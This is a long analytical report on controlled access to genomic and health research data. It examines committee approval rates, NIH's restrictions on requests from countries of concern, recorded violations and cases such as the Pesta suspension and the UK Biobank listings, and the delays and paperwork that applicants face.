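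NCI's staff also often advised applicants, before approving their projects, on what the variables meant and which files they needed. A third of the approved PLCO projects came from NCI's own researchers and grant holders or from centres that had run the trial. The main reason for refusal was that the data couldn't support the proposed study, and people who helped collect the data should seldom propose such a study. The 93 per cent approval rate may partly reflect how well these applicants knew the trial.

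At dbGaP, a signing official at the applicant's institution also screens requests, and the committee's approval rate leaves out those the official stops. When the official notices a missing ethics letter or a collaborator who works at another university, the rate rises and the committee looks more permissive, even though it has done nothing differently. The same would happen if the official became suspicious and declined to sign.

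NCI, YODA and CSDR approve the project first and then ask the institution to sign the agreement. At CSDR, 64 researchers with approved proposals withdrew, stopped replying or did not accept the terms at that stage. They count as approved, although they never received data. If CSDR had required the signature first, as dbGaP does, many of them would have dropped out before they could be counted in the approval rate.

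The United Kingdom accredits researchers who use unpublished official records, which filters out some people at an even earlier stage. Those who fail the training course or never book it can't have a project refused, so a high approval rate for projects from accredited researchers would partly reflect screening by the course.

### What a high rate proves

A committee's refusals cannot have stopped more misusers than the number of applicants it refused. NCI left 16 PLCO requests unapproved in four years, most of them because the data could not answer the proposed research question, so its refusals can have stopped only a few misusers and may have stopped none.

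The ceiling is even lower at YODA. Eight requests ended in withdrawal or closure, and Ross and colleagues give a reason for each. In three, the investigator wanted a download that YODA could not provide. In two, the data did not fit the question, and in two more the investigator never answered a request for clarification. The last investigator had approval but lacked the resources to continue. Of these eight, only the two who never replied might have had bad intentions. YODA's reviewers could hardly have judged the applicants in any case, because YODA removes all identifying details before they read a proposal.

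None of this shows that misusers were approved. An ideal committee facing the 1,000 applicants in the example would approve all 990 honest people and refuse the other 10, for an approval rate of 99 per cent. A committee that approved everyone without reading the forms would have a rate of 100 per cent. The fewer honest applicants a committee refuses, the closer its rate comes to 100 per cent. People who cite a high rate as proof that review is a formality, or as proof that applicants are trustworthy, are assuming a base rate of misusers that the approval figures don't contain.

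A high approval rate weakens the complaint that applicants are often refused. Outright refusal is uncommon at NCI and did not happen at YODA, so any burden on people who apply there has to come from the time and work of applying. The complaint about friction is stronger at NIH, where the rate is 78 per cent, because more than a fifth of requests fail at least once and the applicant has to revise after each failure.

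An auditor could tell the blind committee from the alert one by following the people each approved and looking for eight cases of misuse among 800 or one among 793. Alternatively, a repository could send its committees fictitious applications with plausible proposals from people with bad records, and count how many they approve.

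## Who gets past the committees, and how misuse is found

A committee that spots misusers can have the same approval rate as one that doesn't. A better test is what approved users went on to do, although this reveals only the misuse that somebody noticed. NIH has described 78 breaches of its genomic data rules since 2007, in a list it published and in information it gave to GAO. Court papers and news reports cover a few cases in far more detail, including one in April 2026 at UK Biobank, a British store of health and genetic data.

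### Requests from countries of concern

The US government lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela as countries of concern. According to GAO, researchers in those countries sent roughly 3,300 requests for NIH's restricted genomic data in fiscal year 2023, about 7 per cent of the total. Nearly all came from China. Committees approved around 78 per cent of them, about the same share as for requests from the United States and elsewhere. NIH officials said the committees applied the same considerations to domestic and foreign applicants.

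In April 2024, NIH told its committees to reject every new request from people and organisations in those countries. Doubts about whether a few requests were genuine prompted the rule, and NIH gave GAO three reasons for refusing everyone rather than only the doubtful few:

- Reviewing these requests took a lot of work, and NIH said it could not feasibly do it for an average of more than 2,500 a year.
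- NIH would probably have rejected many of them after review anyway, because it doubted that the applicants' institutions could meet its terms.
- A February 2024 executive order on Americans' bulk personal data might later have forced NIH to cut off researchers it had already approved, which would have disrupted their work.

Researchers who already had access could still apply to renew it for the time being.

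The second reason is hard to reconcile with the approval rate. If many of these institutions could not meet the terms, committees missed something NIH considered important when they approved 78 per cent of the requests. If the institutions could meet the terms, the reason is weak. The first reason is a bigger admission about the limits of screening, because it implies that a review thorough enough to settle doubts about an applicant takes too many resources to repeat 2,500 times a year.

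The rule screens requests by the applicant's address instead of judging each proposal. Based on the 2023 figures, it turns away about 2,600 requests a year that committees would have approved, to stop a much smaller number of others.

The risk that the Chinese government could demand data from researchers is a better argument for the rule than the three NIH gave. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, and an expert GAO interviewed both said that Chinese law lets the government compel companies to share data they have collected. If the government can also compel universities or hospitals, an honest scientist might keep every promise in the agreement until an official asked for the files. Even a careful committee could not detect this risk from the research statement.

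But a rule based on location works only if applicants truthfully report where they are. Two experts told GAO that Chinese businesses use front companies and frequent name changes to hide their origin and obtain genomic data. NIH also warned that restrictions on foreign researchers restrict American ones too and can slow discoveries.

The violation record gives the rule little support. NIH officials said that none of the 40 violations they confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024 involved a country of concern. If users in those countries had committed violations as often as everyone else, about three of the 40 would have been theirs. Even then, there would be about a one in eighteen chance of seeing none, so this is only weak evidence that they behaved better. The record also would not include a government that had secretly copied the data.

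### The 38 cases to July 2018

NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* briefly describes every case NIH had handled since 2007. NIH had approved 42,292 requests by 1 July 2018, and it puts violations at 0.1 per cent of that number. The summary groups the cases by type, such as data security or publication embargoes, but grouping them by who made the mistake shows more clearly what committees could have prevented.

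| Whose error | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approved users and their institutions | 18 | Seven did research outside the approved request; five shared or stored data improperly; four published or presented too early, or tried to; one changed employer without reapplying; one institution had weak security |
| NIH | 12 | Seven errors in files or software settings; four committee mistakes; one refusal that software recorded as an approval |
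| Scientists submitting data | 8 | Three included people who had not consented or had withdrawn; two let human DNA data into an open archive; one used poorly randomised codes; one swapped the restrictions on two datasets; one set the wrong embargo date |

The boundaries are a little uncertain. One of the submitters' errors got through only because NIH had left a software filter switched off.

In 20 of the 38 cases, no approved user was at fault. The other 18 amount to about one for every 2,350 approved requests. The rate per investigator must be higher, because investigators now average about four requests a year.

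*A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data* reports eight incidents involving nine users across 749 approved projects, or about 1 per cent. Most were procedural, and none breached participants' confidentiality. The rate is more than ten times NIH's overall rate, although the data came through the same archive. Part of the gap exists because this rate is counted by project and NIH's is not. The committee was responsible for only six studies, so it may also have noticed more incidents.

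In two of the four mistakes, the committee approved a request it should have rejected. One request proposed research that conflicted with the participants' consent, which committees are meant to check for. NIH says only that the other was approved inadvertently. A third committee approved an application that named no IT director. The fourth did not check whether an applicant who had helped run the original study could identify its participants, and so might have needed ethics approval.

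In the software case, by contrast, the committee made the right decision. It refused the request, but a bug recorded the refusal as an approval, and the applicant downloaded the data. NIH later confirmed that the applicant had destroyed them.

Committees also depend on accurate labels. In three cases, a submitter or NIH swapped the restrictions on two datasets, so restricted data was labeled as open to any research, and vice versa. A committee that correctly compared a proposal with the label could still have approved a use that participants had ruled out. In these cases, the users' research happened to fit the correct restrictions. In another case, a submitter included data from 77 people who had not agreed to broad sharing. Sixty-four approved users downloaded the dataset before NIH asked them to destroy it. Committees could not have prevented this by reviewing the users' proposals.

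Of the seven users who did research outside their request, two also went beyond what participants had allowed. The committees could not have objected to this research, since it was not in the proposals they read. None of the 38 summaries describes a sale of data, a false identity or an attempt to identify a participant.

### The 40 cases that followed

GAO sorted the cases from July 2018 to May 2024 by type. Ten were failures to cite an NIH database in a publication, which GAO did not itself consider a data management or security violation. Seven users did research outside their approved requests, and three broke limits on later use, such as a ban on for-profit research. There were seven security breaches, including compromised servers. Unapproved people obtained data in three cases, and in three others submitters had not removed identifying details. The remaining seven varied, and included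 unapproved users getting into NIH systems.

In the New York Times investigation *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'*, McIntire (2026) counts at least 63 cases since 2007 in which researchers received data improperly, used them for unapproved purposes or left them open to theft. Subtracting the ten missing citations and the five embargo cases from the 78 also gives 63. NIH told the newspaper that it had approved more than 92,000 requests since 2007, so the 63 cases are equal to about 0.07 per cent of approvals.

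The new total also widens the mismatch with GAO's count for 2023, because it implies an average of fewer than 7,000 approvals a year since July 2018.

### Why these counts are minimums

NIH learned of the 40 later violations from committee reviews of the reports that users file when they renew access or close a project, from users who reported themselves, and from whistleblowers. Renewal reports are the most systematic of these sources, but the users write them themselves. A committee can compare a report with the approved proposal and published papers, and can notice an unapproved name among the authors.

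Reviewing published work cannot reveal an unpublished analysis or a copy of the data on a home computer. NIH does not proactively audit whether users encrypt the data or restrict physical access to servers. Officials told GAO that they look into an institution's security after they have reason to suspect an incident, and that comprehensive reviews would be difficult given the volume of research. GAO concluded that NIH may be missing violations and recommended proactive monitoring, and NIH agreed.

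Relying on self-reports probably distorts the mix of recorded cases as well as the total, because honest users report their own mistakes but dishonest users don't report themselves. A list built largely on self-reports will therefore contain many accidents even if deliberate misuse is common, so it can't be used to estimate how common such misuse is.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), another US health agency, had found no security incidents involving genomic research by September 2024. This is weak evidence that none occurred. One CDC programme inspects its users' security at least every two years, but another does not check whether users pass data to unapproved people. There were also few users, with only 12 requests approved since fiscal year 2018 for the restricted genomic data in CDC's national health survey.

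All of Us, an NIH programme that aims to enrol at least a million Americans, is better equipped to detect misuse. Researchers must analyse its data on a cloud platform instead of downloading them. Staff carry out random audits, and the platform alerts them if someone moves a large amount of data or if an unauthorised researcher logs in from abroad. These checks do not depend on users being honest, but they would not catch someone running a forbidden analysis under an approved account unless an audit found it.

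### Suspensions

In the cases up to July 2018, NIH suspended 14 of the 18 users at fault. One lost access for a month, one for two months, six for three months and six for six months. All 14 could then reapply. NIH warned the other four or settled the matter by having data destroyed, an abstract withdrawn or a security weakness fixed.

The lengths of the suspensions are odd if the aim was to protect participants. Three users received six-month suspensions for breaking an embargo, which gives the scientists who collected the data time to publish first. NIH says that breaking an embargo has no impact on participants' protection. A user who posted participants' information on a public website received three months, and one who emailed unencrypted datasets to other approved users received one month.

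NIH also suspended at least three people who had reported themselves, one of them for six months. Such penalties could discourage self-reporting, which the system relies on. NIH seems to have become more lenient since then. GAO says it often imposed no penalty on researchers who identified a violation themselves and quickly corrected it. Of the 40 later cases, eight led to a penalty and 21 did not. Two resulted from NIH's own errors, and NIH was still investigating nine in September 2024.

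NIH can name the user once it knows of a breach, but the binding view also depends on breaches being discovered and penalties being severe enough to hurt, and both are doubtful here. If NIH learned of one breach in ten, a three-month suspension would mean an expected loss of about nine days' access per breach. That is a mild penalty for a deliberate offender, although a suspension might still embarrass a careful scientist. The user's employer can impose far harsher penalties than NIH can.

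### The Cleveland State University case

NIH suspended Bryan Pesta, then a tenured professor of management at Cleveland State University in Ohio, for three years, the longest suspension it had ever imposed on an investigator. *Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ* (White, 2025), a federal appeals court opinion, describes the three requests he made in 2018 for data on roughly 10,000 young people in the Philadelphia area. In April he proposed to study differences in cognitive ability between the sexes, and in July whether ancestry predicts mental health. In September he proposed to study how well polygenic scores, which combine many small genetic effects into one prediction, work across ethnic groups for schizophrenia and educational attainment.

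In August 2019, Pesta and three co-authors published a paper that offered genetics as a partial explanation for differences in average intelligence between African Americans and European Americans. McIntire reports that mainstream geneticists have rejected the group's work as biased and unscientific. In emails that emerged in Pesta's later lawsuit, co-authors discussed how to get the data. John Fuerst, a graduate student, called the focus on sex differences "a sneaky way" to obtain data for racial comparisons. Emil Kirkegaard, a Danish blogger, suggested hiding the purpose of other requests behind medical terms. He added that even if the group never published its analyses, it could use them to confirm its beliefs in private. Pesta denies misleading NIH.

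A committee could hardly have caught the first request, because sex differences in cognition are an ordinary research topic and the evidence of another purpose was in private email. The third request was more revealing. White notes that it listed intelligence as a trait of interest and included a plan to analyse white and African American samples separately. Someone reading all three requests together might also have asked why one investigator needed the same data for three different topics in just over five months.

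*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Kelly, 2026), Pesta's appeal to the US Supreme Court, relies on the third request to argue that NIH punished him under one request for research it had approved under another. NIH did base its finding against Pesta on the July request, and on a different paper from the one that caused the controversy. It held that each project must keep to its own description, whatever the others proposed. This is a reasonable reading of the agreement, but the breach was partly one of paperwork, since a committee had approved research quite close to what Pesta did.

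NIH's other findings do not depend on this argument. It found that Pesta had uploaded participants' data to a server in the Netherlands without approval, and that he had not reported the 2019 paper when he renewed his access the day before it came out. Kelly calls the upload a minor mistake involving a service that other researchers had been allowed to use.

The university had the best chance of catching the mismatch. Eight days before the September request, Pesta asked it for a paid sabbatical to study "why are some people (and groups of people) smarter than others". The court observed that he described his research clearly in that application, unlike in his three requests to NIH. The university approved the sabbatical, but nobody seems to have compared the application with the September request, which the university also had to endorse.

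Outside scientists exposed the case by reading the published paper. They complained in September 2019, and NIH ordered Pesta to stop work on the data that month, but in December NIH and Cleveland State renewed his September request. NIH reached its findings in May 2021, twenty months after the complaints. The university reprimanded Pesta, investigated him and dismissed him in 2022. He sued, claiming retaliation for his views, but the courts found that the university had fired him for misconduct.

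Pesta lost his tenured job, a severe penalty, and it was imposed by the institution that had endorsed his requests, as the binding view would predict. But this didn't recover the data. When NIH rejected Pesta's appeal, it also cited Fuerst's apparent possession of the data and his refusal to destroy them. According to McIntire, Pesta told investigators that he could not say for certain whether Fuerst had copied them from a computer in his home. If Fuerst and Kirkegaard had kept their results private, as Kirkegaard considered doing in an email, the scientists who complained would not have seen them.

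### The ABCD study

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has followed more than 11,000 American children with brain scans, tests and DNA samples. NIH approved Pesta's request for the ABCD data about a year after ordering him to stop work on the Philadelphia data, while it was still investigating him. McIntire asked NIH why and received no answer. This is the clearest failure of review in the American cases, because the warning was in NIH's own files and reviewers did not need to guess the applicant's intentions.

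*Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*, a reply from the scientists who run the ABCD Study, says that Pesta gave NIH misleading information, used the data for purposes he had not described and shared them with an unauthorised person. McIntire counts at least 16 papers by the wider group. The ABCD scientists say that Pesta published no papers using their data, and that the person he shared them with posted material on social media, preprint sites and non-mainstream outlets. The group went on using the data after NIH suspended Pesta. A 2024 book of papers by Fuerst and his colleagues mentions the ABCD Study about 200 times.

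NIH has since tightened access. ABCD Study's *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?* says that applicants must now complete training, work at an approved institution and have no record of data misuse or scientific misconduct. The last condition is the most relevant to Pesta's case, but it would have stopped him only if an open investigation had counted against him, because NIH had not yet made any finding against him when it approved the ABCD request. Training helps people who want to follow the rules, but someone with a hidden purpose can complete it too.

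In 2024, a researcher in China obtained the same data by faking an affiliation with an American university, according to a former NIH official and Terry Jernigan, the study's co-director. A reviewer could have caught this by contacting the university, without judging anyone's intentions. NIH told McIntire that it had made changes to prevent a repeat. The case also shows a limit of excluding applicants by country, which gives them a reason to lie about where they are. NIH had told GAO that no violation up to May 2024 involved a country of concern, so it either discovered this case later or did not count it.

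### UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a charity that shares data on 500,000 volunteers with researchers around the world (Murray, *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, 23 April 2026). On 20 April, it told the government about three listings on Alibaba's Chinese shopping platforms that appeared to offer its participants' data. At least one seemed to cover all 500,000 people, according to heise's *UK Biobank health data offered on Alibaba*. AFP's *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China* (2026) reports that, according to the minister, three research institutions in China had downloaded the data legitimately. Alibaba removed the listings before any sale, according to The Next Web.

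The Commons record on Westminster Brief shows that UK Biobank revoked the three institutions' access, paused access for everyone else and referred itself to the UK's data protection regulator. It later said it had traced the data to particular research projects and banned the individuals and institutions responsible. The agreement therefore let UK Biobank find and punish those who had broken it, but only after the data were on sale.

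The accounts of the incident don't suggest that anything was wrong with the institutions' applications. A rule like NIH's would have excluded all three, along with every other applicant in China. Controlling what users could export would have addressed the problem more directly. Lord Vallance told the House of Lords that before 2024 researchers worked on downloaded copies (Parallel Parliament, *UK Biobank Data*, 2026), but the data in the listings came from the cloud platform, according to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026). A secure platform protects data only if it controls what users can take out, which is why UK statistical offices check results before release. The government asked UK Biobank to keep access closed until it could stop such downloads.

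Heise reports that other Alibaba listings offered help with applying for legitimate access to UK Biobank. If a hired writer can supply a convincing research statement, reviewers learn less about the applicant from it. Paying for help doesn't prove bad intent, since a scientist writing in a second language might want it.

Honest users have leaked UK Biobank data too. Before the listings appeared, the charity had acknowledged that some approved scientists had unintentionally put participants' data on public websites along with their research. It described them as a small proportion of the more than 20,000 scientists it had approved. The Next Web mentions a March 2026 investigation that found dozens of leaks through the code-sharing site GitHub. In *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential puts the number above 500 and complains that the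 charity's review of the Alibaba incident excluded these leaks. Three of the review's six members were trustees of the charity.

If 500 different scientists had each caused one leak, that would be 2.5 per cent of those approved, compared with NIH's 0.1 per cent of requests. The comparison is rough, because one figure counts people and the other counts requests, and the 500 comes from a critic of the charity, but it suggests that accidental leaks are much more common than NIH's self-reports imply. A committee could not have refused these scientists for bad intent, because they had none. Automatic searches of public code sites would be more likely to find such leaks.

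UK Biobank also provides the best example of a refusal that worked. McIntire, citing a 2024 Guardian report, writes that British authorities blocked Kirkegaard and his European colleagues from its data because they were "not bona fide researchers". Members of the group claimed to have the data anyway. UK Biobank rejects the Guardian's account of this and says Kirkegaard had previously claimed access while still trying to get it. If UK Biobank is right, its reviewers kept out a man who became a co-author of the 2019 paper based on NIH's data. Pesta told NIH, however, that Kirkegaard had no access to the restricted files.

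UK Biobank's reviewers asked whether the applicant was a genuine researcher, a question that NIH mostly leaves to the employer. Kirkegaard had also published dozens of pieces in a journal known for race science, so anyone who looked him up could see what he might do with the data. An applicant with the same aims but with a university post and no such publications would have been much harder to refuse.

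## How long access takes and what applying costs

Committees at most of these repositories seldom refuse a request permanently, so the burden on applicants is mainly time and work. Published waiting times differ by a factor of about ten. GAIN's committee approved a typical request 14 days after receiving it in 2007 and eight days after in 2011, according to *A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data*. People who used dbGaP in those years reported waiting for months.

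*Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, published in 2014, surveyed members of the International Genetic Epidemiology Society in October and November 2010. Of 80 who had obtained data from dbGaP, 30 said their first application took less than three months from start to delivery, and another 30 said three to four months. The other 20 waited longer or did not say. The 30 people who had applied more than once reported similar times for their latest application, so experience didn't help much. Only 27 per cent of the society's members completed the survey, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but this bias is unlikely to make a two-week wait look like three months.

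### Two clocks

The committee measured the time from receiving a request to approving it, while users measured from starting the application to having the data. If a committee took two weeks of a three-month wait, other steps took about 85 per cent of the time. These were drafting the request, getting it through the applicant's own institution, agreeing a contract, and downloading and unpacking files.

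The median covers only approved requests, and GAIN's committee did not approve a fifth of the requests it received. The median also comes from a single committee, which NIH had set up to give prompt access to six studies. Many projects need approval from several committees and have to wait for the slowest. If four committees work independently and each meets its own median time for half its requests, all four will do so for only one project in sixteen.

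Not all NIH committees were as quick as GAIN's. An early NIH charge to the committees, *Data Access Committees DACs Charge and Roster*, set no common deadline, stating that timelines "will vary" and that committees would strive to answer in a timely manner. In 2017, Manish Gala of Massachusetts General Hospital told NIH that several committees handled requests in one to three business days. The National Cancer Institute committee's charter promised review within 21 business days, but he said investigators had recently waited two months for both new applications and renewals. He suggested giving people temporary access until the committee could keep up.

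Cathy Laurie, who defended committee review in the same set of comments, agreed that it was generally quick. She added that one missing item in a "rather complicated application" could cause a long delay, and proposed that software check each form before submission.

### Inside the applicant's institution

Some datasets require approval from an ethics board, and many universities require it even when the dataset doesn't. In the 2010 survey, 43 of the 80 dbGaP users went through an ethics review, 13 of them before a full board. Another 16 received a waiver or exemption, and 12 worked at institutions that required no review. Researchers applying for the same data could therefore face very different amounts of work, depending on their employer.

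Edwin Silverman of Brigham and Women's Hospital said researchers could wait months for an institutional review board to decide that work on de-identified data isn't human-subjects research and grant a waiver. He also had to wait for his hospital's IT director to sign off on each request, although the computers were the same every time. He proposed a single IT approval for the whole institution, updated once a year.

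Most survey respondents found it easy to identify a signing official, but five of the Europeans (36 per cent) did not. Many institutions outside the United States have no office that deals regularly with NIH. Two respondents ended up getting their university president's signature.

Joint projects multiply the paperwork and the delays. Jessie Tenenbaum of Duke University belonged to a consortium in which every institution had to get its own ethics decision, file its own request and find its own signing official. Months after Duke got the data, nobody at the partner institutions had access. NIH's new application system, which lets outside collaborators sign one form, should remove much of that duplication.

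It should also help people who change jobs. Richard Shaw of Repositive, a British company, told NIH that his predecessor had spent a couple of months getting access to dbGaP in 2015. When Shaw took over the project, he expected the signing official to change the name on the file. Instead, his predecessor's access had to end and Shaw had to apply again, which took another month. Investigators can now transfer a project online to a colleague at the same institution.

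### Contracts, downloads and wrong files

*Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account from a single group, the Treehouse Childhood Cancer Initiative at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Treehouse compares a child's tumour with thousands of others to look for treatment options, and 11,239 of the 11,485 tumour samples in its collection came from public repositories. Straightforward applications took two to three months to approve, and complicated ones took up to six. It took five to six months on average to go from identifying a dataset to having it ready for analysis.

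Learned and colleagues attribute part of the delay to negotiations over terms, which the university's lawyers had to review. One request to a Canadian partner took more than six months. The Canadians believed that the USA Patriot Act, an American surveillance law, prevented them from sending raw files to California, and the exchange required new agreements and approval from Canada's finance ministry. At dbGaP, the investigator and the institution accept standard terms as part of the application, so the contract adds less time.

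Applicants usually can't look at the files until they have permission, so applying for the wrong dataset can waste months. Treehouse needed measurements of gene activity. An author of a published study told the group which dataset held them, and the group applied and got permission a few months later. The files contained whole genomes instead. The data the group wanted were in another, mislabelled dataset, so it had to apply again. With open data, the group could have found the mistake by downloading the files.

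Treehouse also spent about 350 hours on more than 166 samples whose quality proved too poor to use. Access control caused only part of this waste, since open files can be bad too. But a researcher can check a few files in an open archive and move on, whereas Learned and colleagues say they could seldom judge quality until they had completed the whole access process.

Secure platforms avoid sending out files but can add their own costs. St. Jude Children's Research Hospital moved its childhood cancer data to a cloud service. An early estimate for running Treehouse's analysis there on just under 900 samples was more than $50,000, but the group negotiated a lower price. Treehouse got access 12 months after its first request.

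### Waits outside NIH

Dementias Platform UK gives researchers a single application form for 42 long-running studies of health and ageing. Between November 2017 and January 2019, it forwarded requests to the committees of individual studies, which were meant to answer within 28 days. Answers took a median of 28 days and a mean of 40, according to Bauermeister, Orton and colleagues (2020), in *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal*. If a study had already uploaded its data, the applicant typically got access within 24 hours of returning a signed agreement. Otherwise the upload usually took up to two weeks.

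Those figures are good, but they may understate how long committees take. Of 377 requests the studies considered, the platform closed 78 because the committee or the applicant had not responded after 200 days. If the 40-day mean excludes these requests, counting each as a 200-day wait would raise it to about 76 days. In some cases it was the applicant who had not responded, so the true mean for committees probably lies between the two.

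In British Columbia, Population Data BC supplies linked records on the province's residents, such as hospital stays, prescriptions and school results. Ark, Kesselring and colleagues (2020) report in *Population Data BC* that researchers wait an average of four to six months between submitting a request and using the data. The wait is longer when a request covers data from more public bodies, because each must approve it, or includes more variables that need extra justification. After approval, the researcher completes privacy training and signs a research agreement, a confidentiality pledge, a service agreement and a cost quotation. Staff then build an extract for that project alone.

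Part of this wait is spent on work that dbGaP doesn't do. dbGaP provides a ready-made file, while Population Data BC joins records from several sources, strips out the identifiers and gives each project its own codes so that users can't match people across projects. Ark and colleagues say that there has been no breach of potentially identifying information since 1996. The organisation is reporting on itself, but it logs every transfer out of its secure system, so it has better grounds for the claim than a repository that sends out copies.

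A central permit office can shorten waits. In 2019, Finland passed a law creating Findata, a single authority for permits to use health and social records. Waits for data from several sources had been as long as fourteen months and fell to a few months on average, according to van der Meer, Hesam and colleagues (2026) in *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions*. In the Netherlands, where each data holder runs its own procedure and may charge its own fee, approvals commonly take many months. Van der Meer and colleagues propose software to connect Dutch data holders, so they have a reason to stress the fragmentation, but the Finnish comparison also suggests that fragmentation lengthens waits.

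For British official statistics, a researcher must become accredited before a panel will approve a project, so a first project takes longer than later ones. Van der Meer and colleagues describe the approvals as mostly manual. The US Census Bureau adds a background check for outside researchers, though repeat users may avoid part of that wait.

| Data holder or group | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Source |
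|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN committee, 2007 | Committee receives request | Approval | Median 14 days | *A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data* |
| GAIN committee, 2011 | Committee receives request | Approval | Median 8 days | *A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data* |
| 80 dbGaP users, surveyed 2010 | Start of application | Data received | 37.5% under 3 months; 37.5% 3 to 4 months | *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* |
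| National Cancer Institute committee, 2017 | Request made | Permission | About 2 months, by one user's account | NIH |
| Treehouse, 2019 | Application | Approval | 2 to 3 months; up to 6 | Learned and colleagues |
| Dementias Platform UK, 2017 to 2019 | Request reaches a study's committee | Committee's response | Median 28 days; mean 40 | Bauermeister and colleagues |
| Population Data BC, 2020 | Request submitted | Data available | Average 4 to 6 months | Ark and colleagues |
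| Finland, several sources, before the 2019 reform | Not stated | Data access | Up to 14 months | van der Meer and colleagues |
| Finland, several sources, after the reform | Not stated | Data access | A few months on average | van der Meer and colleagues |

### Why committees are slow

*Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 35 members of genomic committees around the world, conducted between March and June 2022. Of the 33 who gave a typical review time, 14 said a week or less and nine said four weeks or more. The chance of a long review rises with the number of committees a project needs. If 27 per cent of committees take at least four weeks, a project that needs four committees has about a 72 per cent chance that at least one will take that long.

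Twenty-five of the 35 committee members said that serving on the committee was not in their job description, so they fit reviews around their main work. Decision rules also cause delay. Thirteen members said that the full committee reviews each request, and 41 per cent of those who answered said that decisions had to be unanimous. Under a unanimity rule, one travelling member can hold up an application that everyone else has approved.

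Most of the committees are not busy. Twenty members reported fewer than ten new requests a month, which one person could probably handle in a few days. Six members said their committees received more than 100 requests a month, but only two said theirs reviewed more than 100. Staff may screen out some requests before review, or a backlog may be growing. Half the members said demand had risen, and most of the others said it was steady. Lawson and colleagues quote NIH officials who said that "throwing more people at the crank" would not speed up dbGaP.

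When asked what caused delays, 25 of the 35 members named incomplete applications, twelve named checks on the researcher's identity and credentials, ten named disagreements within the committee about what the terms allowed, and eight named checks on the institution. Applicants blame the committee for delays that its members attribute to incomplete applications, and both may be describing the same event. For example, the committee returns a request with a missing letter, the applicant takes a week to find the letter, and the corrected request rejoins the queue.

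The sample is small, and Lawson and colleagues recruited part of it from a working group that three of them lead. They favour standard rules and software for committees, and the Broad Institute, where Lawson works, runs a system of this kind. Their suggestion that members without allotted time work less efficiently is plausible, but the survey did not test it. Only 29 per cent of members were interested in automatic decisions even for data open to general research use, the simplest category.

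### Counting the paperwork

US agencies must estimate how much time their forms take from the public. NIH (2026) put the annual total for dbGaP's forms at 9,784 hours, for everyone who submits or requests data:

| Task | Investigator's time per form | Signing official's time per form | Total hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering a study and submitting data | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 1,699 |
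| First application for data | 45 minutes | 30 minutes | 5,615 |
| Renewal or close-out | 15 minutes | 18 minutes | 2,470 |

Requesting data takes 8,085 hours a year, or 108 minutes for each of about 4,500 requests. NIH values this time at average wages of $49.01 an hour for a life scientist and $59.83 for a university administrator. The total cost is $435,122 a year, or a little under $100 per request. By this estimate, paperwork is a very small part of any research project.

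NIH got the minutes by simulating the process, so they are for someone filling in a form without interruption. In his 2017 comments, Jared Roach of the Institute for Systems Biology gave a different figure for renewals, estimating that they might take an hour per dataset per year and that a large analysis could therefore need more than a full working day for renewals alone. The one-hour estimate for submitting a study looks stranger. David Auble of the University of Virginia told NIH that registering and submitting one had taken over a year, with several revisions to each document. Roach tried for more than a year and failed. Neither man would have been working on it that whole time, but it is hard to believe that either spent only an hour.

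The estimate also leaves out most of the work that users complain about, including the work of the ethics board, the IT director and the university's lawyers, and the work of unpacking the files. Ben Burkley of the University of Florida said his group had to hire a specialist to understand the file formats and decrypt the data. NIH's estimate of its own costs, $7.5 million a year, covers software, hardware and the staff who run the system, including developers, managers and content specialists. It doesn't list committee members, so neither estimate counts their hours.

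NIH's estimate also doesn't account for long projects. It assumes that each request leads to one renewal or close-out, but an investigator who keeps data for three years files two renewals and then a close-out. If the 4,430 requests are all new and the typical project lasts three years, the follow-up forms would take about 7,400 hours a year instead of 2,470, and the total would be closer to 14,700.

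The previous filing put the total at 158,776 hours, about 16 times the new figure. NIH attributes the fall to fewer people making requests and to fewer requests per person, down from ten a year to four. The drop in requests per person explains a factor of 2.5, which leaves a factor of more than six for everything else. A change in how NIH counts is a likelier explanation than so large a fall in demand, which would contradict the committee members who see demand holding steady or growing. GAO's count of 47,200 requests in 2023 also suggests a change in counting. Even if all of them were renewals, the shortest form, NIH's timings would give about 26,000 hours, more than the new total, although GAO may have included some requests that did not go through dbGaP.

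Annual renewal bothers some users more than the first application. Haixu Tang of Indiana University called the initial process "okay" and the yearly renewal, which involves the university's administration, "a bit painful". Laurie found that adding one dataset to an existing project meant resubmitting all the others and rechecking their restrictions. Her committees also wanted ethics approvals renewed three or four months before they expired, so an annual approval lasted eight or nine months in practice.

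Groups that use several sources have to track several sets of rules. Each year of access starts on its own approval date, so renewals fall at different times. According to Learned and colleagues, the International Cancer Genome Consortium asked to be told within 30 days when the list of people handling its data changed. A Canadian agency asked to see manuscripts 30 days before submission, and St. Jude asked for a copy within 30 days of publication. NIH's new system offers a simple renewal for projects that haven't changed, which should reduce the work of keeping access to NIH data.

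### The security standard

NIH added a larger burden on 25 January 2025. Anyone it approves to use controlled genomic data must now attest that the computers holding the data meet NIST SP 800-171, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information on computers outside the government. The standard covers, for example, who can log in, what the system records and how staff respond to an intrusion. NIH's previous guidance for genomic data was much looser, according to *Summary of Recent Significant Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2024), which COGR, an association of research universities, wrote for its members.

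The rule applies regardless of how the research is funded, and it covers outside cloud providers that a university uses. COGR called the costs "substantial", particularly for institutions without a compliant secure system, and warned researchers to budget for them in grant proposals. COGR asked NIH for more time. NIH refused but allowed universities to fall short of some requirements if they had assessed their systems against the standard, done their best to comply and written a plan to fix the gaps.

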